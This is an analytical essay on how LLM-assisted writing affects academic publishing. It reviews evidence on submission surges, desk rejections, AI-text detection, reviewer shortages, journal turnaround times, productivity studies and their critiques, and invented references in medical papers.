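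Having several elite journals increases the reviewing load because authors can submit a rejected paper to the next one. Noisy reviews increase it further because authors learn less from a rejection. In the extreme case, where authors know exactly how good their papers are and can submit them as often as they like, only the best papers are submitted and all of them are eventually published. Reviewing them then serves only to deter weaker submissions.

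In the settings Bergstrom and Gross tried with a single journal, desk rejection left authors, readers and reviewers all better off, though by less when the editor's first judgement was less accurate. If polished writing no longer helps editors judge papers, desk rejection becomes less effective just as journals need it more to handle too many submissions. Journals that share reviewers also have too little reason to desk-reject, because each journal gets the full benefit of a review while tiring the reviewer harms the whole field.

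The model doesn't include AI and fits it imperfectly. An LLM can make a paper easier to reformat and submit, but it doesn't shorten the wait, which is also part of c, so halving c probably overstates the effect. On the other hand, authors in the model can't write a second paper, which is the most obvious thing LLMs help them do. The model also provides little support for the claim that AI has made publishing worse. Less accurate reviewing could raise or lower the quality of published papers, partly because some of the extra submissions are good papers that their authors had underrated.

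If the problem is that authors no longer hold back weak papers, journals could make them choose which papers to submit. *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap* (Lawford, 2026) compares a limit on each author's submissions with a fee per submission. Under a quota, authors submit only their best papers, but someone who has an unusually good year must leave good papers out. A fee avoids that, but when manuscripts are plentiful, a fee that reduces submissions as much as a quota does may be high enough to price some authors out entirely.

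Researchers could test for this loop by checking whether two reviewers of the same paper agree less often as a journal's load rises. If agreement held steady through a large surge, the extra papers would still be a burden, but they would not be leading to further submissions through this loop.

### The cost of false alarms

Screening tools are supposed to relieve this pressure. Suppose a journal runs one on 2,000 manuscripts, of which 100 contain a serious fault. The tool catches 90 of the faulty manuscripts, misses ten, and wrongly flags 5% of the 1,900 sound ones, which adds 95 false alarms. If a person needs 30 minutes to deal with each of the 185 flagged manuscripts, the work takes 92.5 hours, more than half of it on sound manuscripts.

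Checking all 2,000 papers by hand at 30 minutes each would take 1,000 hours. With the tool, checking them takes 92.5 hours, or about 2.8 minutes per paper, so the tool saves time unless a person could check a whole paper faster than that. The table varies one input at a time.

| Case | True alarms | False alarms | Faults missed | Hours on reports | Hand check that would take as long, per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
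| Original figures | 90 | 95 | 10 | 92.5 | 2.8 minutes |
| Only 20 papers are faulty | 18 | 99 | 2 | 58.5 | 1.8 minutes |
| 300 papers are faulty | 270 | 85 | 30 | 177.5 | 5.3 minutes |
| Tool flags 1% of sound papers | 90 | 19 | 10 | 54.5 | 1.6 minutes |
| Tool flags 20% of sound papers | 90 | 380 | 10 | 235 | 7.1 minutes |
| Each report takes two hours | 90 | 95 | 10 | 370 | 11.1 minutes |

The tool takes less time than a half-hour hand check in every row. Only a combination of bad inputs would change that. If the tool flagged 20% of sound papers and each report took two hours, the journal would spend 940 hours, about as long as checking every paper by hand for 28 minutes.

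So false alarms alone rarely make a tool slower than doing the same job by hand. They make publishing more expensive when the journal wasn't doing the job before, as with data sharing at *Science*. Some checks couldn't realistically be done by hand, such as comparing a figure with every figure that other publishers have printed. In such cases all 92.5 hours are new work, and the journal finds 90 faults it would otherwise have missed.

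Each fault takes more staff time to find when faults are rare. Staff spend about an hour on reports for each fault the tool catches when 100 papers are faulty, and more than three hours when only 20 are. If LLMs cause more faults, a larger share of the tool's alarms are true and staff spend less time per fault caught, but their total hours still rise. In the row with 300 faulty papers, 76% of alarms are true and staff work nearly twice as many hours as in the original case.

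Using several tools increases the number of false flags. If a journal ran ten, each wrongly flagging 5% of sound papers independently of the others, about 40% of sound papers would get at least one flag. The work of some 760 honest authors would come under suspicion, and some would have to answer questions about it.

An LLM could also screen the alarms before a person reads them. If it dismissed four in five false alarms and no true ones, 109 reports would remain and the work would fall to 54.5 hours. It would take experiments to measure how close current systems come to this.

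A log of the tool's alarms would test this part of Thorp's argument. If nearly all the alarms were true, false alarms could not explain much of the added cost. If staff spent fewer hours on the tool's reports than they once spent doing the same check by hand, and caught as many faults, the tool would be saving labour.

### Whether more papers mean more progress

The extra checking might be worthwhile if it came with more scientific progress. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it will. Their essay *Could AI slow science?*, published in July 2025 in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, points out that the number of papers published per year grew 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress, on the available measures, stayed constant or slowed. They call this the production-progress paradox.

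They cite a survey in which scientists rated Nobel-winning discoveries from the early decades of the twentieth century about as important as later ones. Another analysis found that 90% of the discoveries that won in 1970 had appeared in the previous 20 years, compared with only 50% in 2015. A third found that "disruptive" papers, which later authors cite without citing the work that came before, make up a shrinking share of the literature.

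Their explanation is that attention is limited. A scientist can read only so many papers a year, and as more are published, readers fall back on work that is already famous. Unusual ideas are more likely to go unnoticed, so authors with careers to protect stick to safe topics. Using AI to speed up writing then does not remove the delay, because the limit is how much scientists can read.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that all the measures are imperfect. The disruption measure doesn't count AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, as disruptive. Nobel prizes may be going to older work because the committees have become slower to recognise discoveries. More importantly, a gap between the number of papers and the number of breakthroughs doesn't show that the extra papers caused it. Perhaps the easy discoveries are gone and each new one takes more work, in which case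 science needs cheaper research. Narayanan and Kapoor think this can explain only part of the slowdown, because better tools keep opening up new fields. More frequent breakthroughs in the fields where AI had increased output the most would seriously weaken their argument.

They don't claim that AI must do harm. They mention projects that use it to find errors in published papers, and want developers to build more checking tools.

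The other reply, from Zhao, is that a verdict on AI should count the labour it saves in research. Suppose an LLM saves an author 20 hours on a paper but adds an hour of work for each journal that handles it. If the third journal to receive the paper accepts it, science as a whole saves 17 hours, yet every editor involved can truthfully report that AI has made the job harder. In Achim's model, too, the knowledge that reviewers verify can fall while the total surplus, which also counts the costs of writing and reviewing, rises because papers are cheaper to produce.

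The 20 hours saved are a gain only to the extent that the author uses them well, for example to run another experiment. Writing another weak paper just gives journals more work. Scientists also use some of the saved time to check the AI's output. In a survey Achim cites, 46% of those who said AI saved them time spent more than a quarter of the savings this way.

Errors that get past the journals also take up readers' time. If 500 people read a paper and each has to spend ten minutes making sure its references exist, they lose 83 hours in total, four times what the author saved. A journal that spent two hours checking the references once would be more expensive to run, but it would save readers far more time than the check took.

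## What journals' own records show

In April 2026 four editors of the management journal *Organization Science* published an analysis of its confidential records. *More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) covers 6,957 first submissions and 10,389 reviews from January 2021 to February 2026. The records include the manuscripts that editors rejected, which should account for much of the extra work if Thorp is right.

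### Counting AI-written submissions

The four editors used Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector that gives each text a score from 0% to 100%. They ran it mainly on abstracts, because the journal's submission system doesn't allow bulk downloads of full manuscripts. Pangram splits a long text into stretches of about 400 words and averages their scores. An abstract usually fits into one stretch, so its score also reflects the software's confidence in its classification. A score of 50% therefore doesn't mean that an LLM wrote half the abstract.

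The editors scored about 230 manuscripts in full to check whether abstracts were a fair guide to whole papers. Papers with high-scoring abstracts tended to score high throughout. But an abstract's score didn't reliably predict the score of an individual paper, and some papers with low-scoring abstracts had a lot of AI writing further in. The results therefore describe groups of papers and can't be used to judge any one author.

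Zhao's complaint that AI-text detectors are very inaccurate seems to apply less to Pangram. In an independent test by the economists Jabarian and Imas, which Gartenberg and colleagues cite, Pangram wrongly flagged fewer than one human text in 1,000 and missed at most 4% of AI texts. It also scored as human nearly all the journal's abstracts from the two years before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, when hardly any author could have used an LLM. According to the online appendix to *More Versus Better*, authors at institutions in non-English-speaking countries scored no higher than others in that period. They would have scored higher if Pangram mistook second-language English for AI writing.

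The 42% rise in submissions is the increase from January 2022–November 2023 to January 2024–November 2025. Gartenberg and colleagues label the earlier period "before ChatGPT", but 12 of its 23 months came after ChatGPT's release. If LLM use was already increasing submissions in 2023, the baseline is too high and the 42% understates the growth.

The flaw in the window makes little difference to the result, as a cleaner comparison using other counts in the study shows. Pangram scored 2,022 submissions from the 23 months before ChatGPT's release, or about 88 a month, and 4,715 from the 39 months after it, or about 121 a month. The monthly average rose 38%, and submissions were still increasing during the later period.

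As total submissions grew, those with scores below 15% became less common and every higher band grew. By February 2026, most abstracts showed some AI writing. Gartenberg and colleagues conclude that AI accounts for nearly all of the increase in submissions, but the shift between bands can't establish that by itself. Suppose a journal's submissions rose from 100 to 142 only because its field had grown, and 60 of the 142 authors had started drafting with an LLM. The journal would receive 82 human-written papers, fewer than before, and 60 AI-written ones, more than the whole increase of 42, even though LLMs had caused none of it.

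The timing still makes AI the most likely explanation. The largest earlier surge in the journal's records, which go back to 2013, was about 20%, during the pandemic. Studies of preprints also find that authors post more papers once they start writing with LLMs. But nobody has estimated how many of the AI-written papers the journal received would have been submitted without AI.

### What editors did with them

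The table shows what happened to the 4,715 submissions that arrived after ChatGPT's release. The last column is calculated from the study's counts and leaves out papers that had gone to review but had no recorded decision.

| AI score of abstract | Submissions | Desk-rejected | Invited to revise and resubmit | Invited, as a share of reviewed papers with a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% | 23% |
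| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% | 24% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% | 15% |
| Above 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% | 15% |

Editors desk-rejected the most AI-written papers far more often than the least AI-written ones, and invited revisions far less often (3.2% against 11.9%). These figures somewhat exaggerate the gap in invitations, because 46 of the 144 most AI-written papers that went to review had neither a rejection nor an invitation to revise, compared with only 6% of the least AI-written ones. Presumably many of the 46 had arrived recently and were still under review. Among reviewed papers with a decision, editors invited revisions for 15% of the most AI-written and 23% of the least AI-written.

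Papers with light AI use, in the 15–30% band, did slightly better than those below it, though the difference in invitations to revise was small enough to be due to chance.

Papers scoring above 30% for AI writing made up a quarter of submissions and a third of desk rejections. Reviewers assessed about 6.5 of these papers for every one that editors invited for resubmission, compared with 4.4 for the least AI-written papers.

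These figures count against one explanation of the extra work, that LLM polish deprives editors of a useful clue. If the polish had fooled the editors of *Organization Science*, the most AI-written papers would have passed the first screen more often than they did. Gartenberg and colleagues think the editors judged these papers weak without recognising the AI text, but they don't test this. Some editors may have recognised the style and thought less of the paper for it, though either way they could still sort papers at the first screen.

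Part of the gap in desk rejections has little to do with AI. Teams based entirely at institutions in non-English-speaking countries had a desk-rejection rate 32 percentage points higher than other teams, and they used AI more. When the editors adjusted only for readability, a fully AI-written abstract was about 30 points more likely to be desk-rejected than a fully human-written one. The difference fell to 19 points when they also adjusted for the authors' location, the date and the handling editor. Heavy AI use was associated with about the same increase in desk rejections for teams in non-English-speaking countries as for other teams, although they might have expected to gain most from it.

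The most revealing check, in the appendix, compares papers by the same person, using 2,447 papers from first authors who submitted at least twice. Across these authors, a fully AI-written abstract was associated with a 25-point increase in the chance of desk rejection. Within each author's own papers, the increase was only 5.5 points, give or take about 11, so the true effect could be zero or as large as 17 points.

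Much of the gap seems to come from who uses AI heavily. Authors with weak papers may turn to LLMs more often, and editors would have rejected many of those papers however they were written. Gartenberg and colleagues reply that this matters little to the journal, which gets too many AI-written submissions either way. That is right only if LLMs led these authors to submit more papers, because otherwise editors would have had the same weak papers to handle without AI.

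### What the readability scores measure

The study's finding that writing got worse rests mainly on a formula called Flesch Reading Ease:

*score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words ÷ sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables ÷ words)*

Between January 2021 and January 2026, the average abstract's Flesch reading ease score fell by 1.28 standard deviations, a large drop after years of little change. Lower scores mean harder text, and the abstracts with the most AI-written text had the lowest scores. Small changes in word length affect the score substantially. An abstract with 25 words per sentence scores about 21 if its words average 1.9 syllables, but about 4 if they average 2.1.

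LLMs do seem to make prose harder to read. The same author's abstracts were about one standard deviation harder to read when an LLM had written them, so the difference can't be explained by poor writers using AI more. The LLM-written abstracts also contained more jargon and more abstract nouns such as "operationalization". AI writing scored better on some other measures, with fewer passive sentences, less hedging and more specific detail.

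But the formula only counts syllables and sentence length, so a false claim in short words scores higher than a true one in long words, and a management paper may need "heterogeneity" where a newspaper would use "differences". The scores are good evidence that editors and reviewers had harder text to read, but not that the research itself got worse. The best evidence in the study on that question is the editors' decisions, which hardly differ once the same authors are compared.

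### AI reviews and the editors' workload

By early 2026 more than 30% of the journal's reviews showed some AI writing. This figure covers only the reviews that people typed into the submission system, about 79% of them, and excludes uses of AI that leave no trace in the text, such as asking an LLM to summarise a manuscript. Silverchair's *Everyone in scholarly publishing has heard the warning* describes a survey of more than 2,000 authors, reviewers and editors in which 53% of reviewers said they used AI for reviewing tasks.

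Gartenberg and colleagues compared different reviews of the same manuscript, allowing for each reviewer's usual habits. AI reviews were about as long as human ones but much harder to read. The editors counted words that signal a topic, such as "mechanism" for theory and "sample" for data. In mostly AI-written reviews, theory's share of these words was about six percentage points higher than in human reviews, and data's share was about six points lower. AI reviews also had more similar mixes of topics than human reviews did.

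Counting words can't show whether a criticism was correct or how serious it was, since a reviewer may need only one sentence to describe a fatal flaw in the sample. Still, a shift from data towards theory is worrying for a journal that relies on reviewers to catch errors, because many errors are in the data.

The journal rejected papers with more AI-written reviews about as often as other papers. The editors suspect that their colleagues ignored the AI reviews and relied on the human ones or on their own reading of the paper. If so, an AI review is about as useful as no review, and someone still has to read it.

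The journal coped with the extra submissions mainly by adding editors. It raised the number of deputy editors, who do the first screening, from six to 11, and the number of active senior editors from about 30 to about 60. The average load per deputy editor stayed about the same, although some now handle more than 250 manuscripts a year, and the load per senior editor fell in some periods. These editors are volunteers, so their extra work would hardly appear in the publisher's accounts. Gartenberg and colleagues did not report turnaround times, so it is unclear whether doubling the number of senior editors kept the journal as fast as before.

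The extra effort seems to have protected readers of *Organization Science*, since nearly all the papers it published had abstracts scoring below 15%. Other journals may have been less well protected. The editors searched for papers they had rejected and found 1.9% of the most AI-written ones in other journals, none of them highly selective, compared with 0.8% of the least AI-written. But the 1.9% is only eight of 412 papers, and many rejected papers were probably still under review elsewhere.

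### Whether incentives are to blame

Zhao blamed publish or perish for the problems that Thorp attributed to AI, and the editors of *Organization Science* largely agree with Zhao. Their follow-up essay, *More Versus Better, Part III*, argues that counting publications worked tolerably well when a paper in a top journal took years of work. Now that a draft takes days, the count means much less, but universities still reward it. The essay concludes that AI tools themselves are not the problem. Lamar Pierce, the journal's editor-in-chief, said in WashU's *Analysis reveals AI's impact on research, journals* that he finds it hard to blame junior scholars for choosing quantity when universities reward them for it.

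Others have made the same objection to editors who ask authors to change. The editors of *Learning, Media and Technology* expected more than 2,000 submissions in 2026 and wrote an editorial proposing remedies. In *What we talk about when we talk about LLM-assisted journal articles*, Belshaw (2026) accused them of "punching down" at individual authors instead of criticising the publishing industry and its incentives.

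Gartenberg and colleagues tried to test the role of incentives. Universities rarely publish what they pay or promote people for, so the editors inferred it from past behaviour. In 2005 the University of Texas at Dallas began ranking business schools by how much they publish in a list of 24 journals, including *Organization Science*. The editors classed schools as "responders" if their output in those journals increased by more than the median between 1990–2004 and 2005–2020. They matched 48 responders with 48 other schools that had published about as much before the list existed, and compared how submissions from the two groups changed after ChatGPT's release.

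Submissions from the average responder rose by 0.10 a month more than those from its match, which is about 1.2 extra papers a year. Nearly all of the difference came from papers with some AI writing:

| AI score of abstract | Extra submissions per responder school per year |
|---|---|
| Below 15% | −0.06 |
| 15–30% | 0.72 |
| 30–70% | 0.38 |
| Above 70% | 0.17 |

This pattern suggests that incentives and LLMs together increased submissions. Responder schools had been under pressure to publish for years, but relative to their matches they sent no more human-written papers, and the additional papers came with AI.

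The test is weaker evidence that incentives caused the increase in poor papers. Well over half of the extra submissions were in the 15–30% band, which editors liked as much as human-written work. The most AI-written papers contributed the least, and their contribution was no longer distinguishable from zero when the editors left out schools in mainland China and Hong Kong. The effect is also small, at about 58 papers a year across 48 schools, while the journal was receiving nearly 400 a year more than before ChatGPT. The matched schools presumably reward publication too, so 58 understates the full effect of incentives, but the test can't show by how much.

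The responders are also defined as schools whose output in top journals grew strongly until 2020. Many were probably hiring researchers and may have kept growing for that reason. New staff who write with LLMs, as most people now do to some extent, would produce the same pattern even if their school paid no bonuses for papers.

Even a much stronger result would not rule out AI as a cause, because the pressure to publish already existed in 2022, when *Organization Science* received far fewer papers. The editors also raise the possibility of submission fees or caps, partly because journals can do little about universities' incentives.

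### Submissions across publishing

A much larger but less detailed record comes from ScholarOne, a submission system that Silverchair sells to publishers. Journals that use it received 3.86 million submissions in 2025, 7% more than in 2024, according to Stephanie Lovegrove Hansen's *The Pressure Point* (2026), which draws on Silverchair's *Future of Peer Review 2026* report. In the first quarter of 2026 they received 33% more than in the same quarter of 2025.

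The 33% quarterly growth in 2026 may not predict growth for the full year. Josh Dahl, who runs ScholarOne, wrote in The Scholarly Kitchen that growth in the first quarter of 2025 was 17%. If growth for all of 2025 was only 7%, growth over the remaining nine months was only about 4%. Growth in 2026 could slow in the same way, or the 33% could reflect a lasting increase in the growth rate.

Submissions also grew faster at small journals. Journals that had received fewer than 15 submissions in the first quarter of 2025 received 81% more a year later, while those that had received more than 1,500 received 20% more. Dahl notes that this pattern would be consistent with people sending low-effort AI papers to journals with little ability to screen them, but that researchers in growing fields might also be finding new places to publish. Chance could also explain part of the difference. A journal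 that usually gets 20 submissions a quarter but happened to get 12 in early 2025 would count as small, and its return to normal would look like growth of 67%, though a lone part-time editor would still have eight more papers to handle.

In 2025 editors at ScholarOne journals desk-rejected 2.49 manuscripts for each one they accepted, up from 1.69 in 2022. This ratio and the 72% growth in desk rejections imply that acceptances also grew, by about 17%. Unless journals lowered their standards, some of the extra papers were good enough to publish.

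In his post, Hansen treats the rising ratio as a sign that the growth isn't a scientific renaissance, but editors also desk-reject papers for lack of reviewers. *Manuscript rejected for lack of reviewers* (Turner, 2026) reproduces a journal's letter refusing Turner's paper because reviewing capacity had not kept up with a "dramatic increase" in submissions. He got a quick answer, and the journal's statistics would record a desk rejection, though nobody had found fault with the paper.

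Silverchair has a commercial interest in how publishers interpret these numbers. It sells the submission system and is developing AI products, and publishers are more likely to buy new software if they believe their editors are overwhelmed. The company acknowledges that vendors benefit from talk of a crisis, and its report concludes that peer review is still working. The counts are probably reliable because the system logs every submission, but outsiders can't check them or find out how much of the growth comes from journals that recently joined the system.

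AI research conferences have also grown quickly. Submissions to NeurIPS, one of the largest, rose by 75% between 2023 and 2025, according to Gartenberg and colleagues, who say the increase overwhelmed its reviewers. It is hard to tell how much of the increase came from the use of LLMs for writing, because the number of people working on AI was also rising quickly. Unlike journals, conferences announce decisions on a fixed date, so extra papers lead to more work or hastier reviews rather than a longer wait.

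### Finding reviewers

Reviewers have become much harder to recruit. NISO's *New Report Highlights Trends and Challenges in Peer Review* (2026), a summary of Silverchair's report by an information-standards body, gives the share of ScholarOne invitations that reviewers accepted as 43% in 2018 and 22% in 2024. Editors now send about 4.5 invitations for each review they secure, nearly twice as many as in 2018. (This is the same finding in another form, since 1 ÷ 0.22 is about 4.5.)

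Invitations to review slightly more than doubled over roughly the same period, but the share accepted fell by half, so editors got about the same number of agreements as before. The pool of reviewers grew by 54%, so the average person in it agreed to fewer reviews.

For every 100 review invitations, editors wait a combined 407 days for people who decline or never answer, according to Silverchair. If 22% of invitations are accepted, that is 18.5 days of waiting per agreed review. The delay to a paper is shorter, because editors can invite several people at once and many of the waits overlap.

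The size of the decline is somewhat uncertain. A drop from 43% to 22% is nearly half, but a commenter on Dahl's post who had read the previous year's report said reviewers' availability fell by almost one-third between 2018 and 2024. The two figures may be based on different measures of acceptance.

Silverchair's *The Future of Peer Review Report* (2025) traces a shift in reviewers' responses to 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT, and says it has deepened every year since. LLMs therefore didn't start the decline. They may have made it worse by adding papers, but the ScholarOne figures don't separate any effect of AI from the existing trend.

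### Whether journals have become slower

There is much less evidence on speed than on volume. Few publishers have released 2025 or 2026 turnaround times that separate reviewed papers from desk rejections and include an earlier year for comparison.

The broadest evidence goes against Thorp. Across ScholarOne, the time from submission to acceptance fell more in 2024 than in any other year since 2018, according to Silverchair's 2025 report. Over the whole period, average publishing times fell by 6 to 19 days in the five fields the report compares. LLMs had been widely available for two years by the end of 2024, so any delays they caused had not yet outweighed whatever was speeding publishing up. However, the figures predate the jump in submissions in early 2026 and exclude papers that journals rejected after a long review.

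Journals got faster even though reviewers became harder to find. When fewer reviewers accept, editors can invite more people at once, which makes more work for editors but doesn't delay authors. They can also send fewer papers to review.

*Decisions and Reviews Statistics for 2025* (2026) reports that *Cyberpsychology*, a journal about the psychology of technology use, received 780 submissions in 2025, 55% more than the year before. Its editors desk-rejected 87% of them and sent 100 to reviewers, only seven more than in 2024. The median time for the first screen rose from seven days to ten, which the editors blame on the larger number of weak submissions. But for papers that went to review, the median time to a first decision fell from 153 days to 117.

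Reviewing improved in several ways. Editors needed 21 invitations per paper, down from 27, and rated 5% of the reviews as poor, down from 13%. Even so, 58% of the people they invited never replied, and 14% of those who agreed to review never did. The journal doesn't explain the improvement. Its editors may have sent out only the more appealing papers for review, or become better at choosing whom to ask.

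Across all submissions, the mean time to a desk rejection or a decision with reviews fell from roughly 41 days to 29. Faster reviewing accounted for part of the drop, and a higher desk-rejection rate accounted for the rest.

*Cyberpsychology* also provides direct evidence of AI errors reaching editors. Since the summer of 2025 it has counted the submissions it rejects for invented references. These made up 9% of submissions in 2025 and 7% in the first half of 2026. Even if the 9% applies to the whole year, that is about 70 papers, while submissions grew by about 277. Most of the growth therefore came from papers whose references were real or whose invented references went unnoticed. The journal added two editors in 2026 and stopped accepting new submissions for the summer. An author who finished a paper in July had to wait for the journal to reopen, and its turnaround times would not include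 that wait.

Two small education journals report shorter turnaround times. Education Technology Quarterly says its average time to first decision fell to nine days in 2025, and Science Education Quarterly reports faster decisions and acceptances.

| Journal and measure | Earlier | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberpsychology, mean time for first screen | 11 days (2024) | 13 days |
| Cyberpsychology, mean time to first decision with reviews | 175 days (2024) | 139 days |
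| Education Technology Quarterly, mean time to first decision | 87 days (average since its records began) | 9 days |
| Science Education Quarterly, time to first decision | 20 days (historical average) | 12 days |
| Science Education Quarterly, time to acceptance | 232 days (historical average) | 184 days |

The fall from 87 days to nine at *Education Technology Quarterly* is the least informative result. The journal desk-rejected 55% of its submissions in 2025, so its average mixes quick rejections with full reviews, and it handled only a few dozen papers. The shorter time to acceptance at *Science Education Quarterly* is better evidence because desk rejections don't affect it. But that journal compares a single year with an average of earlier years, so the improvement may have begun before LLMs.

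Authors' own records can show delays that no single journal's records include. Stuart Turnbull-Dugarte, a political scientist at the University of Southampton, publishes his in *Peer Review Data*. From 2018 to 2026, the yearly average wait for a decision on his reviewed papers ranged from 64 to 102 days, and in 2026 it was 80 days. Over the whole record, his papers needed an average of 2.2 submissions to earn an invitation to revise and resubmit, but those he first submitted in 2026 needed 3.2. One researcher's results in one year are weak evidence, but if the same thing were happening widely, authors would be waiting months longer to publish even though journals' reported decision times had not increased.

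## What studies of the papers themselves show

*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues), published in Thorp's journal in December 2025, examined how LLMs have changed scientific writing. It covered 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and the humanities).

### How much more authors write

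To find out which preprints an LLM had helped write, the team had GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, rewrite abstracts from before 2023. They compared how often each word appeared in the two versions, and used the differences to estimate how much of a newer abstract an LLM had written. They counted an author as an adopter from the month when the estimate for one of their abstracts first passed a threshold. They then compared adopters' monthly output before and after that month with that of similar authors who never passed the threshold. They left out the core AI fields, which were growing quickly anyway.

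Relative to non-adopters, adopters' output rose by 36.2% on arXiv, 52.9% on bioRxiv and 59.8% on SSRN.

These figures are probably too high. Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, pointed out a problem with dating adoption from the first flagged paper. Suppose a program flags one paper in five entirely at random. The month before an author's first flag can't contain a flagged paper, so it tends to be a month with few papers, about 20% fewer than usual. Later months return to normal and look 25% busier by comparison, though the author has changed nothing. In general, if the program flags a share *p* of papers:

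*false gain = 1 ÷ (1 − p) − 1*

Renault and his co-authors rebuilt the arXiv analysis, then replaced the AI detector with flags that carried no information about LLM use. Flagging abstracts that contained the words "data", "paper" or "find" produced an average gain of 0.37 on the study's logarithmic scale, compared with 0.36 with the detector. Random flags produced a gain of 0.30. When the team ran the detector on papers from 2020 to 2022, before ChatGPT existed, there was still a gain of 0.11.

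The original team, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, replied in August 2026 with *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*. They accepted that the artefact was real but argued that it couldn't explain the whole gain. They re-estimated the gain in ways the artefact could not inflate, and found no gain when they applied the before-and-after and control-group methods to data from before ChatGPT.

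| Method | Extra output among adopters |
|---|---|
| Original estimate for arXiv | 36% |
| Authors flagged in 2023, output in early 2024 against early 2022 | 17–25% |
| Gain beyond that from random flags at the same rate | 13–20% |
| Control group that includes authors who adopted later | 7% |

The ranges reflect a looser and a stricter threshold for calling a paper AI-assisted. The second row has no control group, so it includes any general growth in output between 2022 and 2024. The last row is deliberately low, because some authors in the control group were about to adopt LLMs. A reasonable reading is that adopters wrote perhaps 10 to 20% more, and that much of the published gain on arXiv came from the method. The reply doesn't claim that LLMs caused even the smaller gain. An author may start using an LLM because they have a backlog of results to write up.

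*The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* summarises a study of social and behavioural scientists by Filimonovic and colleagues, which found that those who adopted LLMs produced 15% more papers in 2023 and 36% more in 2024. The study also inferred LLM use from the text, so it doesn't prove cause either, but the growth between the two years gives some reason to expect larger effects from later models. The preprint data end in June 2024, before reasoning models and before agents that can carry out a whole analysis.

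Gains of this size can't account for the large increase in submissions at some journals. If half of a journal's usual authors adopted LLMs and each wrote 17% more, submissions would rise by less than 9%, but submissions to *Organization Science* rose by about 40%. Better models may explain some of the difference, and newcomers may explain more. Studies like this largely miss newcomers. The panel that Renault's team rebuilt, for example, included only authors who had posted at least four papers between 2018 and 2021.

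### Complex prose and weaker papers

The finding most relevant to the lost-signal argument is about the preprints' writing style. Kusumegi and colleagues measured the complexity of each abstract with the Flesch formula, which scores text with long words and sentences as more complex. As a rough measure of quality, they checked whether a journal or conference had published each paper by June 2024.

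More complex abstracts were associated with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of LLM help, but a lower chance among papers with them. This reversal appeared in all three archives, and it held when the team measured syllables per word, certain kinds of clause, or promotional language. LLM-assisted abstracts were more complex on average, so the papers that looked most sophisticated by the old standard of complexity now included many that journals did not publish.

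A preprint posted in spring 2024 had only weeks to get published before the data ended. The team adjusted for the month of posting, and also found the same reversal in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a leading machine-learning conference that makes its reviews public. Those scores don't depend on how long a paper has been available.

But publication and review scores both depend on reviewers' judgment, so they can't distinguish weak research from prose that reviewers dislike. *Do Reviewers Still Reward Lexical Complexity?* (Zheng, 2026) offers evidence that reviewers' tastes have changed. It compares human and LLM scores for 32,638 ICLR submissions from 2018 to 2025, which had received 124,615 human reviews. LLMs from a single family scored the papers over a few months in 2025, all with the same prompt, so the standard was the same for every year's papers.

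In 2018, human reviewers scored abstracts 0.142 standard deviations higher for each standard deviation increase in the use of long general-purpose words. By 2025 that advantage had disappeared (−0.015). In the LLM's scores, the advantage hardly changed, from 0.080 to 0.082. A change in the mix of papers should have shifted the LLM's scores too, so Zheng concludes that the human reviewers had stopped rewarding elaborate wording. They still gave higher scores to abstracts with varied sentence lengths, which were becoming less common.

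Zheng's study supports part of the 2025 result, that elaborate wording has lost its value, but only at one conference. It doesn't separate LLM-assisted papers from others, so it can't show whether the relationship reversed. An average near zero could combine a positive relationship in one group with a negative one in the other, or it could mean that reviewers now ignore the wording of every paper. The LLM also read later versions of the papers than the reviewers did, which is a technical weakness.

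Either way, reviewers seem to have adapted, which is better for journals than the 2025 paper suggested. Mathijs de Vaan, one of its lead authors, told AIChE in *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* that reviewers now have more papers to assess and that the weaker ones look good on the surface. If reviewers have stopped trusting appearances, they are less likely to be misled, but they still have to read further into each paper to judge it.

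### Who gains, and what they read

People who write in a second language seem to benefit disproportionately from LLMs. Kusumegi and colleagues had to infer people's native languages from their names and institutions. The table compares two of their groups.

| Archive | Asian names, institutions in Asia | European names, institutions in English-speaking countries |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 37.7% | 23.7% |
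| bioRxiv | 89.3% | 40.0% |
| SSRN | 88.9% | 46.2% |

These estimates have the same timing problem as the overall ones, and it may not affect the two groups equally. The false gain grows with the share of papers flagged, so if authors in Asia used LLMs on more of their papers, their apparent advantage would be exaggerated. The August reply doesn't give corrected figures by group. A larger benefit for authors in Asia is still plausible, because writing in English takes them longer, but its size is unknown. Writing more papers doesn't guarantee publishing more of them, as the desk rejections at *Organization Science* showed.

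The 2025 study also looked at what people read, using records of 246 million visits to arXiv papers. The team compared visitors from the search engines Bing and Google before and after February 2023, when Microsoft added GPT-4 to Bing. Relative to Google users, Bing users became 26.3% more likely to open books, and the papers they opened were about two months newer and less often cited. Authors who adopted LLMs also changed what they cited. Their references included 11.9% more books, were about four and a half months more recent and had 2.3% fewer citations.

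That is mild evidence against the fear that AI would send everyone to the same famous papers. It doesn't show whether the references were any good. According to AIChE, the team counted only references they could confirm were real and did not test whether those references supported the authors' claims.

### Invented references in the literature

References are well suited to an audit because a cited paper either exists or doesn't. The best-known audit grew out of a mistake by Maxim Topaz, who studies medical AI at Columbia University. Topaz told the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily (2026) that he had used a chatbot to polish a commentary and had checked the references himself, but the journal's editor found one that didn't exist.

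He and his colleagues then used an automated system that included an LLM to check the references of 2.5 million open-access papers published between January 2023 and 18 February 2026. They published the results in *The Lancet* in May 2026. Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* reports that they found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 papers. The number of invented references per 10,000 papers held at about four throughout 2023, began to rise sharply in mid-2024 and reached about 57 in early 2026. The share of papers with at least one invented reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

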